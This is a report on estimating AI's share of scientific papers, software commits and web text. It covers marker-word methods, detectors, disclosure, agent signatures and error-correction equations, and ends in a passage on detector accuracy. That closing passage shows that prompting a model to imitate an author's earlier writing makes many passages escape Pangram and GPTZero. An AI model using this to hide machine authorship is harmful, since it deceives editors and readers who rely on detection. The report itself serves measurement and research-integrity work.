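# Measuring the Share of New Scientific and Technical Output Produced by AI

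## What is being counted, and how errors enter the count

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, scientists and engineers have handed a growing part of their work to large language models, AI systems that write prose and code on request. Researchers, journals and companies now try to measure this use, usually as the share of a specified set of items, such as papers, peer reviews or software changes, in which AI had a specified role. Published shares differ widely, sometimes for the same kind of work in the same months.

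In software, for example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the AI company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026. *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* (2026), by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, found signs of AI use in less than 1% of commits (recorded sets of changes to code) to fifteen widely used open source projects in the first half of the same year. Both figures are true, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted lines of code and used internal records to work out who wrote them. RedMonk counted commits, and attributed a commit to AI only if a machine-readable marker on it named an AI tool. Anthropic's engineers surely rely on AI more than the maintainers of an old cryptography library do, but the two figures cannot show how much more, because they would differ even if both groups worked in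 exactly the same way.

### Unit, degree of involvement and denominator

The unit of a count can be a word, a passage, a whole paper, a line of code, a commit or a solved problem. Suppose 100 papers have 200 sentences each, and AI rewrites ten sentences in each of 80 papers. The AI share is then 80% by paper and 4% by sentence. Larger units raise the share because any AI text in an item makes the whole item count. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) counts papers and puts the share at 89% for the end of 2025. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the fraction of sentences, and its figures, which run to September 2024, are all below 25%. The difference in dates explains some of that gap, and the difference in units explains some of the rest.

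The same thing happens with code. Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, searched 5,682 repositories (project folders on the hosting platform GitHub) for markers of AI use. In July 2026, 5.32% of commits had a marker, but 15.4% of the repositories active that month had at least one such commit. Nesbitt also points out that a commit is an odd unit, because it counts once whether it changes one line or ten thousand.

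The count also depends on how much AI involvement qualifies. AI may polish a person's grammar, draft text from notes, do a task under direction or work alone. An item is AI-assisted if a person made it and AI helped, and AI-generated if AI produced the text, code or result itself, whether or not a person then checked it. Liang and colleagues count only text that AI altered beyond spelling and grammar. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts web pages whose text AI either generated or edited.

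Researchers often adopt a definition of AI writing without deciding on one, because their choice of detector determines what gets counted. A detector is a program, usually a trained classifier, that labels a single passage or function as written by AI or by a person. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on texts that people had written with language models, with the model typically supplying about three quarters of the words. One detector flagged 94.2% of the texts and the other flagged 34.1%. *MixDetect* (2026) argues that conventional detectors sort texts into human and AI and cannot measure how much of a text AI edited.

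The denominator is the least visible of the three choices. In autumn 2025, the AI safety group Redwood Research examined a claim by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote 90% of the company's code (*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*). It estimated, partly from private conversations, that AI wrote about 50% of the lines engineers merged into shared code, and nearer 90% if all single-use scripts are included. Anthropic's 2026 figures differ in the same way. The 80% covers lines merged to production, while its leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code.

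AI also enlarges the denominator, because it makes items easier to produce. According to Anthropic, GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and was on pace for about 14 billion in 2026. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that scientists who adopt AI for drafting put out between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on field and background. This estimate may be too high, because it dates adoption by the first month in which an author's abstract looks AI-written, which is more likely to be a month when the author produces more papers. If people in a field write 100 papers a year on their own and AI then adds another 100, the AI share rises from zero to 50% even though people write as much as before.

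Which items go into the population can matter more than which evidence the researcher accepts. Nesbitt repeated RedMonk's count for the first half of 2026, then varied both the sample of projects and the kinds of marker:

| Sample | AI agent as author, or AI named as co-author | All four kinds of marker |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's fifteen projects | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| Repositories behind heavily used packages | 3.57% | 4.13% |

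Accepting more kinds of marker added about half a percentage point, and changing the sample added three. RedMonk had deliberately favoured projects in the older programming language C, while Nesbitt's sample includes many smaller, newer, company-run repositories.

### Four kinds of evidence

Stylometry infers who or what wrote a text from measurable habits of style, such as word frequencies. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, distinguishes examining papers one at a time, as detectors do, from tracking how often certain words occur across all papers. The second approach relies on marker words, which are ordinary style words such as "delve" or "additionally" that language models use more often than people did before 2023. In Gray's data, the proportion of papers containing "additionally" never grew by more than 9% in a year between 2016 and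 2022. It then grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, while the control words red, blue and yellow stayed close to trend. Marker words can become less reliable over time, since authors dropped several of the best-known ones once researchers had publicised them in spring 2024. Light editing is also harder to detect than generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that AI-edited texts lack the combination of traits that distinguishes fully generated text.

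Disclosure is an author's or developer's own statement that they used AI. Journals that require it mostly ask for it in the methods or acknowledgments section. A disclosure is good evidence of AI use, because few people would report use that did not happen. A missing disclosure is very weak evidence that AI was not used, since *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found a statement in only about 0.1% of recent papers. He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure how much use they have to declare and worry about how editors and reviewers will react. According to Gray, the most widely accepted position is that copyediting needs no disclosure, which in practice leaves the decision to the author.

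Agent signatures exist mainly in software. A coding agent is an AI program that edits and runs code by itself, and its signature is a visible trace it leaves on the work. *Agent or Human?* (2026) lists the usual ones: bot accounts, characteristic branch names and a line crediting the AI as co-author. Researchers can easily count these across millions of commits, but not every tool leaves them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) had to exclude OpenAI's agent Codex from its measurements because Codex does not sign its commits. Labels based on signatures can also be wrong. *Agent or Human?* reports that in one research dataset, 5.0% of the pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) labeled "human" contain agent identifiers. A rising count may also mean only that a popular tool has started to sign its work. RedMonk says it cannot distinguish this from real growth in its data.

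Telemetry consists of usage records that a tool or a company logs while people work. It may be the most complete of the four because it can catch AI work that leaves no trace in the finished product, but outsiders see only the number that the company chooses to publish. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported the chief executive's claim from April 2026, but the public learned little about what counted as new code or as generated. Anthropic discloses more. It concedes that its attribution has gaps, and that the lines it does not credit to Claude include automatically generated code that no person wrote by hand either. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's chief executive has an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

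### From flags to a share

All this evidence comes down to flags on items, and some flags are wrong. The false positive rate, f, is the fraction of purely human items that a test flags as AI. The detection rate, d, is the fraction of AI items that it flags. Write β for the true share and q for the observed rate of flags. Flags come partly from human items and partly from AI items, so

q = (1 − β) × f + β × d

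and, solving for the true share,

β = (q − f) / (d − f).

Most estimates in this field use some version of this equation. For example, if a detector flags 5% of human papers and 80% of AI papers, and it flags 3,500 of the 10,000 papers in a hypothetical journal, then q is 35% and the true share is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 40%. Those 4,000 AI papers would produce 3,200 flags and the 6,000 human papers another 300, which adds up to 3,500. The raw count was too low because the detector missed 800 AI papers but wrongly flagged only 300 human ones.

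The estimated share is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it. If the detector catches 60% of AI papers instead of 80%, the same 3,500 flagged papers imply a share of 55%.

For disclosures and agent signatures, f is close to zero, so the equation simplifies to β = q / d, but nobody knows d. When 1% of commits carry a marker, the true AI share is 2% if half of AI commits are marked and 50% if one in fifty is. This is why RedMonk calls its figure a floor.

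A marker word can serve as the flag too. In that case, f is the baseline frequency the word would have today if nobody used AI, which researchers can model but never observe. In an example from Holzwarth and colleagues, the ordinary word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, against a modelled baseline of 33%. Its frequency in abstracts that AI helped to write is unknown but cannot exceed 100%. Setting d = 1 in the equation gives (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), so AI helped to write at least 25% of the abstracts.

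### Text from before ChatGPT as a control

To find the false positive rate, researchers need text that they can safely assume people wrote and that resembles the text they want to measure. Documents from before November 2022 meet both needs. Language models existed before then, but they produced so little public text that practically every flag on an older document is a mistake.

Visokay and colleagues show how much this check can change. They set their main detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a standard benchmark. On web pages archived between 2019 and 2021, the same detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered within particular sites, which suggests that the detector reacted to page templates. To check whether some of those pages were early machine text, the researchers ran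 a stronger commercial detector on a sample of 20,100 old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the first detector had flagged.

The detection rate has to be measured on text known to come from AI, and it can come out too high if that text resembles the examples the detector learned from. The main detector's detection rate on fully AI-generated English text was 0.899 with such examples included and 0.725 without them. Because the detection rate is in the denominator of the equation, using the higher figure would have made the final estimate about 20% too low. After these corrections, Visokay and colleagues put the share of web pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text at about 24% in August 2026.

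To test their whole method, Liang and colleagues mixed known proportions of AI-modified sentences into papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and their estimates came within 3.5 percentage points of the truth each time. They also ran the method on papers from November 2022, when the real share must have been close to zero. It returned 2.4% to 3.4% depending on the field, so estimates that small can't be distinguished from zero.

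Recent text cannot serve as a control because its authors may well have used AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Two commercial detectors flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but nobody can say how many of those flags are false.

A baseline measured on text from before 2022 can become outdated, because people who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its habits or deliberately avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues extend the 2018 to 2022 trend to 2025 and acknowledge that the extrapolation becomes more tenuous each year. They expect such changes in human writing to have a small effect compared with direct AI editing, but even the direction of that effect is unclear.

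### Estimates for populations and verdicts on individuals

A test can be good enough to estimate a share and still be unfair to the people it flags. Take the invented detector, with its 5% false positive rate and 80% detection rate, to a second journal where few authors use AI. It flags 800 of 10,000 papers. The equation gives (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 4%, which is correct: 400 AI papers produced 320 of the flags. The other 480 fell on papers that people wrote unaided. An editor who wrote to all 800 authors would be accusing an innocent person 60% of the time. (A low share is also fragile as an estimate. If the false positive rate were 7% and not 5%, the 4% would fall to about 1.4%.)

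*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) works through the same problem with a better test, one that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays come from AI, a flag is right 95% of the time. If 1% do, a flag from the same test is right about 16% of the time. The share of AI essays can still be estimated by subtracting the expected number of false flags, but judging a particular person requires knowing whether their flag is one of the false ones.

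An average false positive rate also hides differences between groups of writers. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have changed a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date, but the gap between English-only and bilingual web pages shows that error rates still vary with the kind of text. Detectors also flag text that AI has only lightly edited, a use many journals allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* had a language model lightly edit human-written abstracts, and one commercial detector flagged 64% to 80% of the results while another flagged 38% to 49%.

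In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues knew of no conclusive finding when they wrote about the case. Schnell's distinction between whether a text resembles machine prose and whether a particular person wrote it applies here. The second question requires a different kind of evidence.

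### The share AI writes and the share nobody checks

Much of the concern about these numbers is about oversight, meaning people's actual ability to check, understand, correct and refuse what AI produces. Even a perfect estimate of the true share β does not measure that. A scientist who has AI translate a paper and then checks every sentence may count the same as one who submits a generated paper unread. A team with a lower AI share can also have more unchecked AI code. If AI writes 90% of one team's code and people properly review all of it, the unchecked share is zero, whereas if AI writes 20% of another team's code and people review half of that, the unchecked share is 10%.

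Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review Claude's code instead of writing their own. It also reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. The figure of more than 80% does not measure how closely engineers reviewed the code.

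## Biomedical and astronomy papers: counting the words that language models favour

Scientific papers carry no agent signatures, and few authors disclose AI use, so researchers mostly estimate AI's share of the scientific literature from vocabulary. Many now use an approach from biomedicine, which Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted from studies of excess mortality in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Those studies compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years, and the paper compares how often words appear with the frequency expected from earlier years.

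### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Kobak and colleagues took 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 from PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, and recorded which words each one contained. For each of 26,657 words, they drew a straight line through its frequency in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024 to get an expected frequency. They left out 2023 because AI could already have affected it. A word's excess is the difference between its actual and expected frequencies in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" was already too common to increase that many times over, but it appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts.

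Vocabulary changes a little every year, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each year from 2013 to see whether 2024 was unusual. Between 2013 and 2019, no word rose more than one percentage point above its expected frequency. There were up to 190 excess words a year during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 454 in 2024. Pandemic words such as "remdesivir" named things that people were studying, whereas nearly all the excess words of 2024 were matters of style, and two thirds of those were verbs. It is hard to think of anything except language models that would make researchers across medicine start writing "underscores" and "showcasing" at the same time. The researchers used the 379 style words as their list of marker words.

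If 5.2% of abstracts contain "potential" only because of AI, that excess means AI had a part in at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true share must be higher, because AI also edits abstracts without adding that word. Kobak and colleagues therefore counted abstracts that contained any word from a set. They used a fixed rule to select 291 rare words, which gave a minimum of 13.6%. They also picked ten common words by hand, such as "additionally" and "crucial", to make the excess as large as possible, which gave 13.4%. The average, 13.5%, is their lower bound for 2024. For comparison, the same calculation with four words for COVID-19 gives 6.9% for 2021, when research on the disease peaked.

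The two sets have no words in common, so their agreement suggests that the choice of words made little difference. But both depend on the same extrapolation from 2021 and 2022, so they would share any error in it.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

Holzwarth and colleagues, who include two researchers from the earlier study, wanted to estimate the share itself, not just a minimum. They analysed full texts instead of abstracts, using 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Every paper came from the archive's open-access subset and had introduction, methods, results and discussion sections, so the sample leaves out most review articles and everything behind a paywall. The researchers kept the 379 marker words but calculated each word's baseline from more data, fitting a straight line to the 60 months from 2018 to 2022.

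Even with a single word, the minimum share of AI-assisted abstracts is higher than the word's excess. In the earlier example of "these", the excess was 17 percentage points but the minimum was 25%, because a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway and so added nothing to the excess.

The 25% would equal the true share only if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", which is false. So the researchers looked for a set of words large enough that practically every AI-assisted paper contains at least one. In 2022, 17% of papers contained none of a set of 251 marker words, and in 2025 only 5% did. Holzwarth and colleagues' baseline implies that about 16% would have contained none in 2025 if nobody had used AI. If AI-assisted papers almost never lack all 251 words, nearly all of the 5% are unassisted. That 5% of all papers is also about 16% of the unassisted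 papers, so unassisted papers make up 5/16 of the total, or about 31%. AI helped with the other 69% (the published figure, from unrounded numbers, is 68%).

A set of marker words can be too small or too large. With only the 200 rarest words, the minimum AI-assisted share of abstracts in December 2025 is 11%, because many AI-assisted abstracts contain none of them. With too many words, nearly every human paper also contains one, and the calculation divides one tiny number by another. The researchers tried 19 frequency cutoffs, discarded those with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and kept the one with the highest minimum. This rule is sound as long as every candidate really is a minimum, but if the baseline for one set is too low, its minimum will be too high and the rule will tend to pick it.

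They then tested the procedure on simulated collections of 100,000 papers with known AI shares, and its estimates were within two percentage points every time. The simulated human writers used each marker word equally often before and after AI arrived, so the procedure had the correct baseline. The test supports the arithmetic and the rule for choosing words, but it does not show whether the straight line still holds in 2025.

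For full papers, the estimates are 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025. Kobak at first thought the team had miscalculated, according to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*. Part of the increase from the earlier 13.5% comes from the new method and a different selection of papers, which together give 31% for abstracts from 2024. The estimate for full papers from that year is higher, at 52%, because a full paper offers more places to use AI. The rest of the increase is growth during 2025.

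Holzwarth and colleagues also estimated AI use in each part of a paper. Long sections offer more opportunities to use AI than short ones, so they repeated the estimates on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. These are the results for December 2025:

| Part of the paper | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
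| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper without abstract | 89% | 40% |

Authors use AI most when arguing and summarising, and least when describing procedures. Although 89% of papers show signs of AI somewhere, only four in ten passages do, so the 89% figure does not mean that AI wrote most of the biomedical literature.

The 2025 estimates range from 28% for the UK to 85% for South Korea. The combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for all others. Researchers who write in a second language plausibly use AI more, but the figures for English-speaking countries are fragile. At least one marker word already appeared in 92% of their papers in 2022, compared with 96% in 2025. The estimate therefore depends on whether a few percent of papers would have contained a marker word without AI, and shifting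 the baseline by one percentage point moves the 37% by about ten points. Kobak and colleagues had raised a different doubt about such comparisons in 2025, that native speakers may use AI just as often and be better at deleting words that sound unnatural.

### Why other estimates differ

Siler (2026), in *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, analysed many more papers and arrived at a lower estimate. Using 7.3 million full texts from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS, Siler estimates that 12% of articles from 2023 and 57% of those from 2025 show signs of AI influence. Siler scored each article by how often it used 228 marker words relative to its length, then compared the distribution of scores before and after 2022.

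Holzwarth and colleagues argue that this method necessarily underestimates the share of AI-assisted papers. It treats the overlap between the old and new distributions as human writing, which would be correct only if human and AI-assisted papers never had the same score. But some people use "crucial" often and some AI-edited papers hardly contain it, so the method counts AI-assisted papers with ordinary scores as human. If the scores of human and AI-assisted papers overlapped by a quarter, a true share of 76% would come out as 57%. That would explain the difference from the biomedical estimate almost exactly, but the quarter is an invented figure. Siler's articles also come from many disciplines, which differ widely in how much they use AI, so part of the difference may be real.

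Surveys offer a check that does not depend on vocabulary. In mid-2025, the publisher Wiley found that over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite this as support for their 77%. But the two figures are not closely comparable. Wiley asked only a few hundred people, some of them outside academia, and a survey counts people while the vocabulary method counts papers. A paper with six authors can count as AI-assisted if only one of them used AI. Earlier surveys gave lower figures. In spring 2024, 28% of 5,229 researchers said they had used AI to edit a paper, against an estimate of 52% for papers from that year. Use was growing quickly and people may underreport it, so these numbers do not contradict each other. Surveys make an estimate of 13% for 2025 very hard to believe, but they are not enough to choose between 57% and 77%.

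Topaz and Bahl raise a more basic objection, which Lee (2026) reports in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*. They argue that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many papers involved AI, and that researchers should not use it to infer who uses AI and why. The second point is strong, because the country estimates depend heavily on the baseline and on authors' skill at removing marker words.

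Lee applied the excess-word method to 398,296 Korean-language abstracts. To check whether ordinary changes in vocabulary could produce a false excess, Lee ran placebo tests on years before ChatGPT, when the right answer is zero. With sets of words, the false excess was at most 2.9 percentage points. The same statistic gives a minimum of 33.0% for the first eight months of 2026, far more than ordinary changes in vocabulary produced in earlier years.

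This shows that something new happened, but it does not fully answer Topaz and Bahl, because it leaves open how many papers a given excess represents. For the same 2026 abstracts, Lee obtains minimums of 16.1% from single words and 33.0% from sets of words, and an estimate of 72.1% from Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator. The minimums are compatible with the higher estimate, but the largest figure is more than four times the smallest, entirely because of the method. To turn an excess into a share, researchers need to know how strongly AI assistance changes the vocabulary of a real paper.

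### Astronomy papers, with declared users as a yardstick

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) analysed 207,111 papers that astronomers had posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2015 and June 2026.

They also tried Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator on these papers. It returned 47% for 2025 with 38 marker words, but 51% with ten words that have nothing to do with AI, such as "galaxy", "redshift" and "observed". This happened because the median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

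The biomedical figure of 89% for full papers may be too high for the same reason, if biomedical papers have also grown longer in ways the baseline does not capture. The estimates from 255-word passages avoid this error because the length is fixed. In December 2025 they were 67% for abstracts and 68% for discussion sections, so growing length cannot explain most of the biomedical result.

Saad and Ting avoid the problem by counting marker words relative to a paper's length. Suppose researchers in one branch of astronomy use one marker word per thousand words when writing without AI. A 6,000-word paper should then contain about six marker words if written without AI, and about 18 if AI assistance triples the rate. The statistical model estimates the proportion of papers in each group. It allows the human rate to change over time and to differ between eight subject areas, since cosmologists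 and instrument builders write differently.

The example assumes that AI triples an author's use of marker words, but the true multiple is unknown. If marker words become twice as frequent across the whole literature, it could mean that every author uses AI and it doubles the rate, or that one author in three uses AI and it quadruples the rate. Saad and Ting therefore looked for papers whose authors state that they used a language model, excluding false matches such as the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude. They found 392 such papers, which used marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the human rate from before 2020 and neutral words at only 1.05 to 1.2 times that rate.

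The model uses these declared papers as examples of AI-assisted writing. Without them, it assigned 57% of papers to an "assisted" group based on the neutral words alone, but it no longer found such a group once they were included. The researchers also planted known shares of artificial AI-assisted papers among real papers from before 2020. The model recovered the planted share to within two or three percentage points as long as AI raised the marker rate at least 2.5-fold.

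The calibration could be off, as Saad and Ting acknowledge, because authors who declare AI use may not resemble those who use it without saying so. The estimate for 2025 rises by 22 percentage points if declared papers contain marker words at twice the rate of undeclared AI-assisted papers, and falls by 4 if they contain them at half the rate. The first case seems more likely if people who hide their AI use also remove the obvious words. Declarations may also be unreliable. An editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, who blogs as telescoper (2026), writes in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* that authors who declare AI use tend to understate its extent.

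### Why the baseline matters more than sample size

The declared papers show how much AI assistance raises the rate of marker words, but they cannot show how often unaided astronomers would use those words today. Marker words were already becoming more common before 2020. Saad and Ting therefore ran their model with three assumptions about what would have happened next without AI:

- The earlier rise continued in a straight line. This gives the lowest estimate, because the trend accounts for some of the recent increase.
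- The rise stopped in 2020. This gives the highest estimate, because the model then attributes every later increase to AI.
- Marker words drifted as much as the neutral words did. The result lies between the other two.

Their main estimate, which uses the straight line, puts the share at 20% for 2024, 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. The 2025 estimate has a statistical error of plus or minus 8 percentage points, at 95% probability, and ranges from 54% to about 80% depending on which of the three baselines is used. When the researchers also varied the calibration and dropped the requirement that AI use never falls from one quarter to the next, the 2025 estimate never went below 36%.

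The "minus 0" means only that none of the three baselines gives less than 54%. A baseline that rose faster after 2020 than before would give a lower figure, and this could happen if astronomers began using more of the words that AI overuses when writing on their own.

Collecting more papers would not improve the estimate of the AI share much, because researchers already know almost exactly how often marker words appear in samples of this size. In the biomedical study, 5% of papers lack any of the 251 marker words, and with 100,000 papers the sampling error on that figure is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The estimated baseline, meaning the share of papers that would contain at least one of these words without AI, is about 84%. If it were really 80%, the AI share would be 75% instead of 69%, and if it were 88%, the share would be 58%. A larger sample cannot settle which baseline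 is right, because nobody can collect papers from a 2025 without language models.

The choice of words adds further uncertainty. Saad and Ting had taken their 38 marker words from studies of other fields, so they also drew up a list of 34 words from astronomy itself. These words had risen in all eight subject areas in 2023 and 2024, and 32 of them were still well above their baseline in the following two years. With the astronomy list, a quicker and less exact version of the model gave 80% for 2025, compared with 67% for the borrowed list. The full model gave 54% with the borrowed list. The astronomy words may detect AI use that the borrowed ones miss, in which case 54% is too low.

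Disclosure is far less common than AI use, whatever the exact share. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers contain a declaration, or about one for every 66 papers with a trace of AI. This ratio depends on the uncertain 54% estimate and on how many declarations the search missed. The researchers checked 150 undeclared papers from 2024 to 2026 and found no missed declarations, but a sample that small can only show that the search missed them in fewer than about 2% of papers. If it missed close to 2%, the ratio would be nearer to one in 20. Conventions also vary by field. Abrishami, in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model.

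### Marker words that fade and marker words that spread

"Delve" became famous as a sign of AI writing in early 2024, and its frequency in astronomy papers peaked that year, then fell back towards its old level. "Underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. Across all 38 marker words, Saad and Ting's model estimates that the rate in AI-assisted papers was 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 and 1.5 times by 2026. A method that assumed a constant effect would register this decline as a fall in AI use. Saad and Ting's model can detect the weakening effect because it re-estimates the effect in each period from the declared papers.

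The words have faded, but how much is less certain. In a simpler calculation outside the model, Saad and Ting found that declared papers in 2026 used marker words at close to three times the background rate, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 1.5. The two figures probably use different baselines, since the model's baseline keeps rising after 2020. Either way, the estimate of 87% for early 2026 is less reliable than the one for 2025, because when AI-assisted and unassisted papers use marker words at similar rates, a small error in the baseline causes a large error in the share.

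Marker words fade partly because authors avoid them, and probably also because the AI models change. In Lee's Korean data, the marker words changed between 2025 and 2026. A Korean model released in late 2024 reproduces the words that peaked in 2024, which fits the idea that each generation of models overuses different words. If so, a list of words from 2024 will miss more AI writing each year, even if nobody tries to hide it. The list used by Holzwarth and colleagues is partly protected because it includes very common words, such as "these" and "potential", which few authors would think to remove. But the method will still count AI-assisted papers as human if they contain none of the listed words.

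Human writers who pick up AI's vocabulary push the estimates up, because the method counts their own words as AI use. Lee cites evidence of this effect in speech, as words such as "delve" became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Kobak and colleagues accept that their method cannot separate this effect from direct AI use, but they expect it to be much smaller and slower.

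Marker words increasingly appear together in the same papers, which is some evidence that people aren't just picking them up one at a time. If they were, the words should be scattered fairly evenly across papers. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) looked at 12 marker words in 2.4 million full texts from PubMed Central. The correlation between using "underscore" and using "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024. Lee found a related pattern in Korean. Abstracts from 2026 that contain a word on the rise are less likely than others to contain a plain verb that has become less common (7.3% against 12.7%), as though the whole text had changed style at once.

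One would expect this pattern if a language model rewrote the text, but also, as Lee acknowledges, if an author had adopted the entire style. The evidence therefore makes human imitation a less likely explanation for most of the excess but does not rule it out. Imitation will probably matter more with time, and the methods cannot measure it.

### Polishing and ghostwriting

None of these methods can separate papers that AI polished from papers that AI wrote. Saad and Ting's 54% explicitly includes papers in which AI only corrected the grammar of one section. Their method would miss a paper in which AI supplied the ideas or the code but people wrote every sentence. Kousha and Thelwall likewise state that their results cannot distinguish between generated text, edited text and a general change in writing style.

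Most of the available evidence suggests that researchers use AI to polish their writing. Saad and Ting found that nearly all the declarations they read mention grammar, clarity or language editing, and they conclude that much of the AI use they detect is probably help that journals already allow. But the declarations are self-reported, and researchers have an obvious reason to describe their AI use as modest.

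Lee's results, by contrast, give reason to doubt that light editing explains all of the marker words, at least in Korean. Lee had language models from several companies write or edit 1,437 abstracts under various instructions and compared the vocabulary with that of real abstracts from 2026. When the models only edited a text, they added so few marker words that even editing every abstract with AI would not produce the frequencies in the real ones. Drafting and heavy rewriting could. The result depends on the models and the wording of the editing instruction, and authors may ask for much heavier edits than Lee did, so it does not provide an estimate of how much AI drafts.

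The *Open Journal of Astrophysics* is receiving a flood of submissions from people who use AI to quickly produce plausible but scientifically flawed papers. Telescoper objects to these, but not to papers by competent scientists who use AI to work faster. Both kinds of paper can contain the same marker words. Andrew Gray, who has made similar estimates from word frequencies, told 王 that this makes it hard for journals to filter out the bad ones.

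## Preprints and published papers: scanning whole texts with detectors

Unlike word counts, detectors classify each paper individually, and researchers then count the flagged ones. In biomedicine the two approaches disagree widely. For 2025, a detector scan found AI-written passages in 12.4% of papers, whereas Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 77% from marker words. Knowing what makes a detector flag a text helps explain the gap.

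### How a detector works

Developers train a modern detector on pairs of texts about the same subject, one by a person and one by a language model. If the human texts were chemistry papers and the AI texts were blog posts, the detector might learn to recognise chemistry rather than AI writing. *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) shows how to make such a pair from an economics paper. A language model receives the paper's title, the name of a section and the first 60 words of a passage, and continues in the same scholarly style for about 550 words. The human half of the pair is the paper's original continuation of that passage.

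A neural network learns from many such pairs which patterns of wording separate the two kinds of text. The developers of Pangram, a commercial detector that researchers increasingly use, then test an early version on new human texts, collect the ones it misclassifies as AI-written, and retrain it with those added. These extra examples of human writing that resembles AI text are meant to lower the false positive rate.

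Pangram cuts a long text into overlapping windows of a few hundred words and gives each window a score. A window counts as AI-written if its score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold mislabels fewer human-written windows but misses more AI-written ones.

Many researchers count a paper as soon as one window exceeds the threshold, so small errors add up over a long paper. A 12,000-word paper contains 40 separate windows of 300 words. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written window in 1,000, and the errors are independent, about 4% of entirely human-written papers of that length will have at least one false flag. Researchers therefore have to measure the error rate for whole papers directly, on papers from before ChatGPT, rather than infer it from the error rate for short passages.

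### From early failures to current accuracy

Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was, on the theory that language models pick likelier words than people do. People writing in a second language also tend to use common words and constructions. This probably explains why detectors in 2023 wrongly flagged most of the English essays by non-native speakers in the experiment that Schnell cites. Some tools still have this fault. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports tests of detectors on academic papers that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, and the detectors that rely on predictability did worst.

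The best commercial detectors have improved greatly. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four language models write a counterpart to each. At thresholds of 0.5 and above, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 3.8% of the AI ones. Its competitor GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed up to 3% of the AI ones. General claims about "AI detectors" mean very little, though, because an older open-source detector flagged about nine in ten human passages.

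The passages came from news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, so the results may not hold for scientific prose. A detector that makes no errors on 1,992 texts could also still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.15%.

The research group Epoch AI ran a newer test that includes scientific writing, using detector versions from June 2026. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 495 human passages, a third of which were by scientists. When a language model wrote from a short prompt, Pangram caught all 297 passages and GPTZero missed two. Both detectors did much worse when the model was given five passages by one author and told to imitate the style. Pangram then missed 25 of 99 scientific passages, and GPTZero missed 24. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did the imitating, Pangram missed 16 of 33. Scientists can easily write this kind of prompt because they usually have earlier papers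 of their own.

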